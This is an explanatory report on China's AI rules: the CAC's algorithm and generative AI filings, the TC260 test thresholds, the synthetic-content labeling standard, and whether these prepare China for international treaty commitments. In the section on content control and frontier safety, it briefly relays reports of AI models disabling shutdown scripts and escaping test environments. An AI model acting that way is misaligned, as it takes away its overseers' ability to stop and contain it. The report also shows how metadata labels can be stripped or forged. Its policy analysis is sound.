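# China's domestic AI rules as groundwork for binding international commitments

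## China's AI rules and the treaty question

China was one of the first countries to write binding rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2022, providers of many public-facing AI services in China have had to file their algorithms with the state, assess the security of their products and, more recently, label what their models generate. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the party-state body that regulates online content and data, leads this regulation. Over the same period, governments have begun to discuss international limits on the most capable AI systems, and an agreement without China would leave out some of the world's leading developers. Does China's early, centralized regulation of AI make it easier for the country to accept binding international commitments?

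China's domestic AI rules could plausibly serve as groundwork for binding international commitments. A state that joins a treaty must make its own companies comply, which takes laws, an agency with authority over the companies, and some knowledge of who is building what. China has some of each. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that many Chinese experts feel their country already has a fairly comprehensive governance structure while the United States lacks even a basic federal one, and that some of them ask why Washington keeps presenting itself as the leader of the safety conversation. But rules written for domestic purposes may be of little use for enforcing a treaty, and a government able to keep a commitment may not want to make one. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, says that close work on China's domestic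 AI governance "rarely intersects with concrete treaty design".

### The regulators

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank in Washington, describes the CAC as China's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The CAC is a state agency and, under a second name, the office of a Communist Party commission. It has led the drafting of most AI-specific rules and runs the filing and security assessment procedures.

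Several ministries co-sign what the CAC writes. For the first two sets of rules the CAC issued the drafts alone, as Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, records, and the ministries added their names to the final texts. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, a survey for lawyers, sets out who does what:

- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes AI as an industry and helps to write standards and ethics rules.
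- The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, pursues fraud, deepfake offenses and other crimes that involve AI.
- The State Administration for Market Regulation deals with competition and consumer protection, including algorithms that discriminate between customers.

The technical detail comes from TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. It formally belongs to the national standards administration and works under the CAC.

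AI diplomacy involves other government bodies. Foreign Ministry officials, rather than a technical expert, led the Chinese side at the 2024 US-China talks on AI in Geneva, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) lists the Foreign Ministry, the Ministry of State Security, the armed forces, the CAC and the economic ministries among the Chinese bodies with a stake in AI safety talks. A single agency may therefore lead the drafting of domestic rules without having sole say over what China promises other governments.

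### The ranks of Chinese norms

Chinese official texts on AI differ greatly in legal force, and foreign commentary often runs them together. Six kinds matter here.

| Kind of norm | Who issues it | Example | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The National People's Congress (the legislature) or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law, with a clause on AI since 1 January 2026 | Binding, and superior to all regulations and rules |
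| State Council regulation | The State Council (the cabinet) | Regulations on Network Data Security Management, in force since January 2025 | Binding, below laws |
| Departmental rule | Ministries and agencies, alone or jointly | Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services | Binding, below State Council regulations |
| Mandatory standard (GB) | The State Council, or a body it authorizes | GB 45438-2025, on how to label AI-generated content | Binding technical requirements |
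| Recommended standard (GB/T) | The national standards administration | GB/T 45654-2025, on the security of generative AI services | Voluntary, though regulators refer to it |
| Non-binding framework | TC260 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | None in law |

The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023) sets the order of the top three in the table. Higher-ranking rules are not necessarily more detailed. The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law, at the top of the table, commits the state to supporting innovation while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and safety supervision, but Legal 500 notes that it gives companies no detailed duties. China has no general AI law, and most of the practical detail is in the CAC's own measures and in standards.

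The legal limits on departmental rules would affect how China could implement a treaty. Under the Legislation Law, these rules must implement a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order, and without such a basis they may not add to the obligations of citizens or organizations. If China agreed abroad to make developers test every large model for knowledge useful in building weapons, the CAC could write that duty into a departmental rule only if a higher-level law or State Council measure supported it. The existing laws on cybersecurity and data might be enough, but a wholly new duty could well require action by the State Council or the legislature. The co-signatures also stem from the Legislation Law, which requires departments that share responsibility for a matter to either ask the State Council for a regulation or issue a rule together.

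Standards fall outside this ladder and take their force from the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). The law bans the sale or provision of any product or service that fails a mandatory standard. The permitted grounds for a mandatory standard include protecting life and national security, which could in principle cover severe harm from AI. The state only "encourages" the adoption of recommended standards, but that understates their weight. According to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in China*, the recommended standard GB/T 45654-2025 contains guidance on the filings that a provider may need before it can offer a service to the public. A company that ignored the standard would therefore risk its own approval.

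The AI Safety Governance Framework has the least legal force of the six and covers the broadest range of subjects. It classifies AI risks and suggests countermeasures, and TC260 has issued three versions in three years. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released in September, lists dangers including AI systems that improve themselves, cyberattacks that AI agents launch on their own, and the loss of human control. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar in Beijing, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework is not mandatory but serves as a benchmark, which regulators may follow in supervising AI products. It may therefore be an early sign of where binding rules are heading, but nobody yet has a legal duty to address dangers that appear only in the framework.

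### Four sets of rules

The CAC and its partner ministries built the current system in four steps. Each date is when that set of rules took effect.

- **1 March 2022: recommendation algorithms.** These rules cover the software that selects and ranks what people see online. The CAC had published a draft in August 2021.
- **10 January 2023: deep synthesis.** This is the Chinese legal term for generating or altering text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes by algorithm. The ministries signed the rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.
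- **15 August 2023: generative AI.** The Interim Measures cover services that generate content for the public in China.
- **1 September 2025: labeling.** Measures on marking AI-generated content took effect together with the mandatory standard that spells out the method.

Rules on AI companions and other services that imitate a human personality followed, taking effect on 15 July 2026. Lawyers call this a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators write narrow rules for each new technology or use as it appears and rely on the general cybersecurity and data laws for the rest. The approach is quick, and the recommendation rules took effect about six months after they were drafted. It also ties rules to particular kinds of service, whereas an international agreement on the most capable models would probably attach duties to the model itself, whatever product uses it.

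China's AI rules did come early, and a central agency issues them, but it does not simply dictate their content. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that Xi Jinping and other top leaders sometimes set the direction, while mid-level officials, academics, journalists and technology companies shape what the rules contain. He disputes the common view that the leadership hands them down as edicts. A 2020 magazine article about food delivery workers whose routes and deadlines an algorithm set caused a public outcry, and within a year the draft rules on recommendation algorithms included provisions on workers' schedules. Technology companies also persuaded regulators to replace the ominous word "deepfakes" with "deep synthesis". Domestic companies would presumably try to influence a treaty as well.

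### Content control and frontier safety

The origin of the rules matters more for the treaty question than who helped shape them. Sheehan traces the first two sets to the Communist Party's long-standing concern with how people create and spread content online. The recommendation rules began as a response to the news app Toutiao, whose algorithm chose stories for each reader and so weakened the Party's control over what the public saw. Providers must now "actively transmit positive energy" and keep a way for staff to intervene manually in lists of trending topics. This is content control, meaning regulation of what people can see, say and share, which in China includes whether it is politically acceptable. The requirement to file and undergo a security assessment reflects the same concern, since it applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity", meaning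 those that can shape public opinion or move people to act.

Frontier safety, by contrast, means preventing severe harm from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Such harm includes help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control, where an AI system acts outside effective human oversight and people cannot readily stop it. A chatbot could answer every question about Chinese history in a politically acceptable way and still help someone culture a pathogen.

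The dangers also differ in timing. Harmful content does damage once it reaches an audience, so it makes sense to check a service before the public can use it, but a model can cause severe harm without an audience. TC260 cites reports of models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, and of others that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. The Interim Measures, however, exclude research and development that the public cannot access.

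The two aims overlap, because a filter built to block banned political speech can also be set to block instructions for making a nerve agent. How far they overlap is one of the main points in dispute.

### Treaties, declarations and dialogues

"Binding" has two meanings in this debate. A departmental rule binds companies inside China, and the ministries that wrote it can change it. A binding international commitment is an obligation the Chinese state accepts under international law, which other governments can then hold it to. China could have many domestic AI rules without making any international commitment on AI.

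States usually make binding international commitments through treaties, which are written agreements under international law. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, to which China is a party, requires states to perform their treaties in good faith and bars them from using domestic law to justify a failure to do so. A government that signs a treaty and then finds that its agencies lack the powers to carry it out is still in breach, so a cautious government has some reason to put those powers in place first.

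A declaration records a shared position but creates no legal duty. China joined the best-known one on frontier AI, the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, as did the United States and Britain. The follow-up process in Seoul added pledges by companies, which *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes as voluntary. A dialogue commits a government to even less, because officials only meet and talk. China and the United States launched one on AI in May 2026, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organization Concordia AI. Dialogues and declarations can lead to treaties, but a government can take part in both for years without giving up any freedom of action, so China's presence at such meetings is weak evidence that it would accept an obligation.

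### Three views

Observers draw three different conclusions from all this.

- **The rules prepare China to commit.** Filing and assessment give regulators working tools that they could turn toward severe risks, a possibility that Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI raises in Ng's talk *AI Policy in China*, and a state with such tools can accept international duties at lower cost.
- **The rules control content.** They took shape around public opinion and social stability, so they leave the gravest risks largely aside and give China little practice in what a treaty on frontier AI would demand.
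- **Political interest decides.** China will bind itself if its leaders judge that an agreement serves the country and that rivals will keep to it, and the state of its domestic law has little to do with that judgment.

The content-control view is much weaker if binding Chinese rules, and not just guidance, include duties to guard against severe risks. The argument from preparation also depends on whether Chinese agencies can do what a treaty would require, such as inspecting models before release or showing foreign governments that a company has complied. If China has tended to legislate before signing treaties on other subjects, that would support the idea that domestic rules make it easier to join a treaty, but would not prove it, because a government that already intends to sign may pass the laws in preparation. If China often signed first and wrote the rules afterwards, political interest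 looks like the better explanation.

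## How algorithms are registered and AI services approved

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in China normally goes through two procedures, which English-language accounts often treat as one. It enters its algorithm in the national algorithm registry, and it files the chatbot with the authorities as a generative AI service, which brings a much closer review. The Chinese word for both is *beian*, roughly "placing on record". In practice, filing a generative AI service differs little from getting a license, because a company that launches without filing can be made to stop offering its product, even though the term suggests that the company only reports and the authority takes note.

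Suppose that Heron, an invented company in Beijing, has finished training a language model and wants to release it as a chatbot app.

### Whether Heron has to file

Article 2 of the Interim Measures limits them to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. According to AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), an English version in a database of AI laws, they do not apply to companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. Heron could therefore train and test its model and let its own staff use it for years without filing anything under these rules. Article 22 extends the Measures to models that a company offers through a programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software call the model.

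Article 17 further limits the duty to file and undergo a security assessment to services with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity. The phrase comes from a 2018 CAC rule, which gives examples including forums, chat groups, short video and live streams, and then adds any other service that gives the public a channel for opinion or can mobilize people for a particular activity. The AI rules do not define the phrase more closely. According to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), it covers in practice all public-facing AI services in China, including image generators and APIs open to users, whatever country the model comes from.

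Heron's chatbot plainly qualifies, though an assistant that only Heron's employees could use would not. If Heron built its app on a model that another company had already filed, it would need only a lighter procedure, registration (*dengji*) with the local CAC office. Many businesses are in that position, and Zhu and Lü (2026) write in a law-firm note, *Has Your Company Filed Its AI?*, that companies often underestimate the question of whether they can simply connect a model and go live.

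| | Algorithm filing | Filing of a generative AI service | Registration of an app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Recommendation, search, ranking, filtering, scheduling and generative algorithms | A generative AI service, with the model behind it | An app or function that calls a model already on file |
| Where | Online | Online and at the local CAC office, then the national CAC | Local CAC office |
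| Review | Check of the paperwork | Consultation, testing and evaluation | Record-keeping, without prior approval of substance |

### The algorithm registry

Algorithm registration is the older of the two filings. Guiding opinions issued in 2021 proposed it, and the provisions on recommendation algorithms made it binding from 1 March 2022. The CAC opened an online portal and published the first entries that August. Article 24 gives a provider ten working days from the start of a service to file, so the text does not strictly require registration before launch. But Pi and colleagues describe registration as a precondition for market access, and some app stores now require a registration number before they list a new app.

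It submits three groups of information:

- **The company:** its business license, identification for its legal representative and for the employee responsible for the algorithm, a signed commitment, and the record that websites and apps in mainland China need in order to operate.
- **The algorithm:** its category and purpose, data sources, model architecture, logic and safeguards, together with a security self-assessment.
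- **The product:** where in the app users meet the algorithm, what it does there, how many people use the app each month, and what controls it offers over personalization and use by minors.

The self-assessment follows one of seven CAC templates, which cover different kinds of algorithm. One is for scheduling algorithms, the kind that led to the public outcry over delivery workers. Templates for recommendation and ranking focus on bias, manipulation and users' freedom of choice. Those for generative AI put national security, misinformation and harmful output first, and also cover model and data security. Heron would use the generative AI template for companies that serve end users directly, while companies that supply other businesses use a separate one.

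The state therefore learns a fair amount about how Heron's system works. The public sees the algorithm's name and category, the company, the application, its main purpose and the registration number, in language that Heron drafts for publication. Until late 2026, the CAC released these entries in batches as Word documents, which anyone who wanted an overview had to download and combine.

On 9 November 2026 the CAC replaced the portal with a single system for generative AI, algorithm, deep synthesis and blockchain filings, according to its *Notice on the Launch of the Filing System for New Internet Technologies and Applications* (2026). People can search the new site by company, filing name or number, according to IT Home's news report *CAC Launches Filing System for New Internet Technologies and Applications* (2026). The CAC said searching would be easier but did not announce wider disclosure.

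Later rules reused the existing registry instead of creating new registries. The deep synthesis rules extended it to synthetic images, video and voices in 2023, and Article 17 of the Interim Measures refers providers to the filing procedure in the recommendation provisions. In 2025 regulators added the labeling of AI-generated content to the same process. The registry began with news feeds but now mostly records generative AI. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 registered algorithms by November 2025, of which 67.3 percent were generative AI services and another 20 percent were generative technology supplied to other businesses.

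### What the Interim Measures demand

Article 4 sets out five groups of content duties. Heron's chatbot must uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and must not produce prohibited content, which includes terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity, harmful falsehoods, and incitement to subversion and separatism. Heron must take effective measures against discrimination at every stage, including the choice of training data. It must respect intellectual property and fair competition, as well as other people's health, reputation, privacy and personal information. It must also work to make the service more transparent and its output more accurate and reliable. Only some of these duties are political, and European or American regulators would recognize much of the rest.

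Article 7 requires Heron to use training data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, obtain consent for personal information unless another legal ground applies, and take steps to improve the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of the data. Article 8 requires clear rules and spot checks where people tag data by hand. These provisions narrow the research exemption retroactively, because once Heron offers the model to the public, officials can ask where its data came from, including data it gathered while it was still outside the Measures.

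Article 9 makes Heron responsible as the producer of the content, so it cannot blame the machine or a user for what the chatbot writes. If Heron discovers illegal output, Article 14 requires it to stop and remove the material, correct the model, for example by further training, and report to the authorities. If users break the law through the chatbot, Heron must warn them, restrict their use or cut off their access, and it must keep records and report these cases too. Other articles cover complaints, users' data and overuse by minors.

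Article 19 lets officials inspect providers. On request, Heron must explain its training data, tagging rules and algorithm, and give inspectors technical and data support. The inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential. This power to obtain information is broad, but it applies only to providers of public services, so it does not cover a model kept inside the laboratory.

One provision, Article 6, encourages international exchange and participation in writing international rules on generative AI. It appears alongside clauses on chips, computing power and public data, and it places no duty on anyone.

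### What changed between the draft and the final text

The CAC published a draft of its generative AI measures on 11 April 2023 and the final text three months later. Han Kun (2023), a Chinese law firm, described the revision as substantial, with more tolerance for immature services and more emphasis on innovation. A comparison of the final text with AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* shows where the CAC relaxed its requirements.

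| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Security assessment | Every generative AI service for the public | Services with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity |
| Research | No explicit exemption | Exempt unless the public can use it |
| Training data | Provider guarantees truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Provider takes effective measures to increase them |
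| Generated content | Must be true and accurate | Provider takes effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability |
| Illegal output | Retraining within three months to prevent a repeat | Correction of the model, without a deadline |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where other laws provide no penalty | None of its own |

The draft would have required developers to guarantee that a language model's training data was true and that its answers always would be. No developer could have done this, so every chatbot would have been in breach from launch. The final text instead requires developers to make an effort to ensure accuracy.

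The change to the security assessment mattered less than it seems. Article 6 of the draft required an assessment before any generative AI service reached the public, while Article 17 of the final text requires one only for services that can sway opinion or mobilize people (Library of Congress, 2023). If regulators apply that condition to every public-facing service, as Pi and colleagues found, the two versions differ little. The research exemption had a larger effect because it made clear that a developer could build and use a powerful model privately without coming under the Measures.

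### The test standard

The Measures require a security assessment but don't describe the test. TC260 set out the details in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services* (TC260-003), issued on 29 February 2024 (Morrison Foerster). A recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in April 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that this standard covers 31 risks and the whole life of a model, from data collection to monitoring after release.

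The list of risks in TC260-003 also has 31 entries, and it turns the five content duties in Article 4 into things that testers can check:

- Eight concern content that violates the Core Socialist Values or is otherwise illegal, such as incitement to subversion, separatism, terrorism, violence and obscenity.
- Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, region, sex, age or health.
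- Five concern business conduct, including breaches of intellectual property and trade secrets.
- Seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy, reputation, and physical and mental health.
- Two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers in services that need a high degree of reliability, such as medical information.

Weapons and loss of control have no heading of their own in this list.

Heron has to prepare a list of keywords and three banks of test questions. TC260-003 set these figures:

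| Item | Minimum size | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 10,000 words, with at least 200 for each of the eight risks in the first group and 100 for each kind of discrimination | None; Heron uses the list for filtering and testing |
| Questions on all 31 risks | 2,000, with at least 50 for each of the eight risks in the first group and for each kind of discrimination, and 20 for each of the other 14 risks | At least 90 percent acceptable answers in a random sample of 1,000 or more |
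| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | At least 95 percent refusals in a random sample of 300 or more |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | At most 5 percent refusals in a random sample of 300 or more |
| Training data, checked by people | Random sample of 4,000 items | At least 96 percent acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | Random sample of 10 percent | At least 98 percent acceptable |

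Heron runs the 90 percent test three times, using human reviewers, a keyword search, and a classifier, which is a smaller model that sorts answers into acceptable and unacceptable. A chatbot that declined every political question would do very well on the refusal test, but the bank of questions that the model should answer includes some about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes. Heron fails if the chatbot refuses more than 15 questions in a sample of 300 from this bank. It therefore has to train the model to discuss sensitive subjects in an acceptable way, which is harder than blocking them.

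The thresholds also allow a chatbot to pass with 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000. That tolerance is reasonable for offensive jokes but would be far too high for working instructions to build a weapon.

Heron runs much of this testing itself. It compiles the keywords, writes or buys the questions, and grades the answers. It must then submit the keyword list and question set with its application, so officials can judge whether the test was hard enough as well as whether the model passed.

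### Who decides

Along with these lists, Heron submits its user agreement, its rules for tagging data and a longer self-assessment than the algorithm registry requires. It cannot finish the process online. It must apply through its local CAC office, where officials consult with the company over several rounds and test the model. Beijing's office runs a telephone line for inquiries and applications, as its notice *One Newly Filed Generative AI Service in Beijing* (2026) shows.

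Pi and colleagues point out that the offline part of this review has no explicit legal basis. Article 17 briefly mentions a security assessment and an algorithm filing, and the closer examination of the model developed from there in practice. The CAC can therefore change what it looks for without amending a rule, but Heron has no fixed procedure to cite if officials keep asking for changes.

The national CAC makes the final decision. It periodically announces how many services have completed filing at the national office, while apps that call a filed model complete their registration at the local office. Heron can launch once it appears on the list. It must then display the model's name and filing number prominently or on the product's details page, and label what the chatbot generates.

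What officials require is much clearer than how carefully they test. Pi and colleagues worked from published documents and could not observe how regulators verify a technical submission, or whether regulators have enough skilled staff to do it. The paperwork proves that a company gave the state detailed information about its model, but not that anyone in the state examined the model closely.

### After the launch

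Heron has ten working days to report a change to its filed information, and twenty working days to cancel the entry if it closes the service. The rule is simple for a change of address or owner, but developers often replace the model behind a chatbot, and the new version may be far more capable than the one officials tested. In September and October 2026 the CAC recorded 133 new filings of generative AI services but only one changed filing, though the list has more than a thousand services. Companies may be submitting new versions as new filings, or most upgrades may not count as a change to the filed information.

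Offering the same product on a new device or for a new use can require another step. In July, the Beijing cyberspace office's *Announcement on Seven Filed On-Phone Generative AI Services* (2026) listed Apple Intelligence among seven filed AI services that run on phones. Apple completed filing for its use on tablets and laptops in November, according to a headline in Yicai's *133 More Generative AI Services Complete Filing* (2026). If Heron gave its chatbot a human personality and marketed it as a companion, the rules of July 2026 would also apply. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, explains that such services must undergo a further assessment once they reach thresholds such as one million registered users.

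The penalties in the Interim Measures are mild taken alone. Article 21 first refers to existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress. Where those laws have no applicable provision, officials can issue a warning, criticize the company publicly or order it to correct the fault. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. Criminal liability remains possible under other laws. Chambers reports that the founder of the AI service Alien Chat is facing prosecution over pornographic content it generated.

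Losing access to users probably worries most companies more than a warning. The CAC can take down a service that has not filed, and app stores must check a service's compliance before listing it. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, the CAC dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to *Artificial Intelligence Monthly* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. The product count covers many kinds of violation, so it does not show how many companies had skipped the filing, but it does show that regulators act against AI products in large numbers, at least over content.

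### How many services have filed

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had registered, according to the latest official totals in the CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services, September to October 2026* (2026). The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert gives totals for 2024 in *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, and the regulatory news service MLex gives totals for 2025 in *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

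| Date | Services filed | Apps and functions registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The first ten months of 2026 brought 497 new filings, more than the 446 in all of 2025. Registrations grew faster, by 520, as more businesses built products on models that others had filed. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot were on the list by the spring of 2025, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025).

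These are counts of services, not of advanced models, and a small company's customer assistant counts as much as a leading general-purpose chatbot. The algorithm registry is larger because it covers more kinds of system and more small companies. Its 5,822 entries came from 3,787 organizations, 76 percent of which had registered only one algorithm. Tencent had the most, with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23 and Baidu with 19. DeepSeek had two, and its first entry appeared in June 2024, seven months before it released the model that made it famous. Nothing in the registry set it apart from thousands of other organizations.

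Financial incentives may also have raised the totals. Pi and colleagues report that several local governments tie subsidies to registration, with Shenzhen offering up to one million yuan for each registered algorithm. Some companies therefore have a reason unrelated to safety to file sooner and register more algorithms, so the registry's growth may be partly a result of industrial policy.

### How the registry compares with Britain's

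Pi and colleagues compared the Chinese registry with the United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which government bodies publish records of the algorithms they use. They examined each system's purpose, legal basis and coverage, the information it requires, and how the authorities publish and update that information. They read 26 official documents, including laws, guidance and the templates that applicants fill in, and analyzed the published entries, 5,822 in China and roughly eighty in the United Kingdom.

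China's register covers companies, collects detailed information before or around a product's launch, and releases little of it. Britain's register covers public bodies, which describe their own tools at length on a searchable website. Nobody in government checks those descriptions, and an agency can use a tool it has failed to register. Registration became mandatory for British central government departments in February 2024, but without penalties.

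A British police tool for predicting domestic abuse shows the weakness of disclosure without review. Its record, published in 2022, lists 46 risk factors and commits the police to an impact assessment before they use the tool. By 2025 the police had neither added the assessment nor updated the record, though other sources showed that they had put the project on hold. A Chinese company that let its entry lapse like this would break the ten-day rule, but a Chinese citizen could not have read the 46 factors.

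Pi and colleagues conclude from this contrast that a register can do more than inform the public. It can also control entry to the market, give officials a picture of a whole industry, and provide a structure to which they can keep adding requirements. China's registry has done all three. The comparison is limited because a government has more reason to police companies than to punish its own departments, so some of the difference comes from whom the registers cover rather than how officials designed them. The evidence from China is strongest for the last function, since successive rules clearly show that the CAC can add new kinds of AI service to the registry. Outsiders cannot see the quality of its reviews.

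## How synthetic content is regulated and labeled

The filing procedures cover a service as a whole, but China also regulates the individual texts, pictures and recordings it generates, the people who make them and the platforms that spread them. The deep synthesis provisions of January 2023 assigned responsibility for this content, and the labeling measures of September 2025 added a technical format for marking it. Other governments have written similar labeling requirements, so a common international standard is easier to imagine for labeling than for other parts of the Chinese system.

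### The deep synthesis provisions

Deep synthesis covers much more than deepfakes. According to AGORA's English text of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), it includes chatbots, cloned voices, generated music, face swapping, image repair and three-dimensional scenes. The provisions give duties to service providers, which offer a tool; technical supporters, which supply the technology behind it; and users, who make or spread content with it. If Heron, the invented Beijing company, licensed a video model to a dating app, the app's operator would be the service provider and Heron the technical supporter.

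Most of the duties fall on the service provider. It must verify each user's identity, for example by mobile phone number, identity card or the state's online identity service, and may not let unverified users publish. It must review both users' inputs and the tool's outputs, and keep a library of features that identify illegal or "negative" content. When it finds such content, its duties to act, report and penalize the user resemble those in the Interim Measures. If someone uses the tool to spread false information, the provider must also take steps to refute it.

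Editing someone's face or voice requires that person's separate consent, but Article 14 only requires companies to prompt the user to notify the person and ask for it. Because the article does not require companies to check that the user did so, the protection is weaker than it looks. Companies must, however, arrange a security assessment of any tool that generates or edits faces or voices, and of tools whose output might affect national security or the country's image.

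Article 6 forbids providers and users from using deep synthesis to make or spread fake news, but it does not define "fake news". It also bars content that harms the image of the nation or disturbs economic or social order. A fabricated earthquake video clearly breaks these rules, but officials have wide latitude to decide whether satire does.

Technical supporters must register their algorithms on the same terms as service providers, according to the translation in CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law. Heron would have to register its video model even if only the dating app served the public. This is one of the few places where the rules apply to the company that built the model as well as to the product that uses it.

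The provisions already required providers to put an unobtrusive mark on everything their tools produced and a conspicuous one wherever the public might be misled, and they prohibited anyone from removing either. But they did not specify what the marks should look like or where in a file they should go, so one company's platform could not reliably recognize another company's mark.

### What people must be able to see

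The CAC, the industry and police ministries and the broadcasting regulator issued the labeling measures in March 2025. The measures distinguish explicit labels, which people can see or hear, from implicit labels, which are stored in the file's data for machines to read. The mandatory standard GB 45438-2025, which Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* translates in full, specifies details down to the size of the lettering.

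| Medium | Form of the explicit label | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Words such as "AI-generated", or a superscript "AI" | Beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle |
| Image | Words at least 5 percent as high as the shortest side | Edge or corner |
| Audio | A spoken notice, or a rhythm of short-long, short-short | Beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle |
| Video | Words at least 5 percent as high as the frame's shortest side, for at least two seconds | Edge or corner of the opening frame; middle and end optional |
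| Virtual scene | Words | Edge or corner of the opening frame; later points optional |
| Chat window | Words on constant display | Beside the content, or at the top, bottom or background of the window |

The audio rhythm is Morse code for "AI". Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's Network Management Technology Bureau, wrote in February 2026 that it was chosen because some clips are too short for a spoken notice, according to a translation in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. The rhythm will mean little to listeners who do not know the convention. Yu also wrote that the superscript for text borrows from the trademark sign.

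Users can ask for a copy without the explicit (visible or audible) label. Article 9 of the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, allows the provider to supply one if its service agreement makes clear that the user is now responsible for labeling. The provider must also keep the relevant logs for at least six months. Film studios and fraudsters alike would have reason to request unlabeled copies. The exception covers only the explicit label, so the hidden label stays in the file.

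### What the file must record

The hidden label goes into the metadata, the descriptive information stored inside a file, such as the date and camera model in a photograph. GB 45438-2025 adds a field whose name includes "AIGC", short for AI-generated content. It has seven entries:

- **Label:** "1" if the content is AI-generated, "2" if it may be, and "3" if a platform suspects that it is.
- **ContentProducer:** the name or code of the company whose tool made the content.
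- **ProduceID:** the unique number that this company gave the item.
- **ContentPropagator:** the name or code of the platform that distributes it.
- **PropagateID:** the platform's own number for the item.
- **ReservedCode1 and ReservedCode2:** space where the producer and the platform can store data that protects the label against tampering, such as a digital signature.

None of these entries includes the user's name. But Heron, the producer, has checked its users' identities and keeps logs, so an official could probably find out who made the video by asking Heron about the video's content number.

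The measures encourage but do not require digital watermarks, which are signals hidden in the picture or sound itself. Yu acknowledges that the industry regards watermarks as robust, but says the CAC chose metadata because many small and medium-sized websites lack the technical capacity for anything more complex.

Platforms check the metadata of uploaded files. If it shows that a file is AI-generated, the platform treats this as confirmed and places a clear notice around the content. If the file has no such metadata but the user declares it to be AI-generated, the notice says that it may be. If there is neither metadata nor a declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of generation, it marks the file as suspected AI content. A user's declaration therefore leads to a weaker notice than metadata does, although metadata is easy to edit.

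### A generated video from tool to repost

Suppose Heron runs a public video generator, and a user named Lin uses it to make a ten-second clip of a flooded subway station. Lin posts the clip on one platform, and Wu, a stranger, downloads it and posts it on another.

| Step | What they must add | What they must read | What they must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron generates the clip | A caption on the opening frame; an AIGC field with the value 1, Heron's name and a content number | Nothing | Logs for six months, if Lin takes a copy without the caption |
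| Lin posts it on platform A | A declaration that it is AI-generated | Nothing | Both labels |
| Platform A publishes it | A notice around the video; its own name and number in the field | The AIGC field | Heron's entries |
| Wu posts it on platform B | A declaration | Nothing | Both labels |
| Platform B publishes it | A notice; its own name and number in place of platform A's | The AIGC field | Heron's entries |

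If the clip measures 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the caption must be at least 54 pixels high. Heron first enters itself as both producer and distributor, and platform A then replaces it as distributor. When platform B replaces platform A in turn, platform A disappears from the record, even if millions of people saw the clip there. An investigator can therefore use the label to trace the clip back to Heron, but not to learn how it spread. Yu says recording every platform would make tracing easier but would raise the cost of storing and processing files.

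### Where the chain breaks

If Wu recorded the clip off the screen, the new file would lack the AIGC field. Cutting the first two seconds as well would remove the only caption that the standard requires. Platform B would then depend on Wu's honesty or on its own ability to spot traces of AI, and Yu confirms that the system does not oblige platforms to detect generated content. Article 10 prohibits maliciously removing labels, as well as tools that help with this, but screen recorders and video editors have many innocent uses.

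The label can also be forged because the digital signature is optional. Someone embarrassed by a genuine video could add an AIGC field to a copy and circulate it. The measures prohibit this too, but a platform that relied on the field would tell its users that the genuine video was AI-generated.

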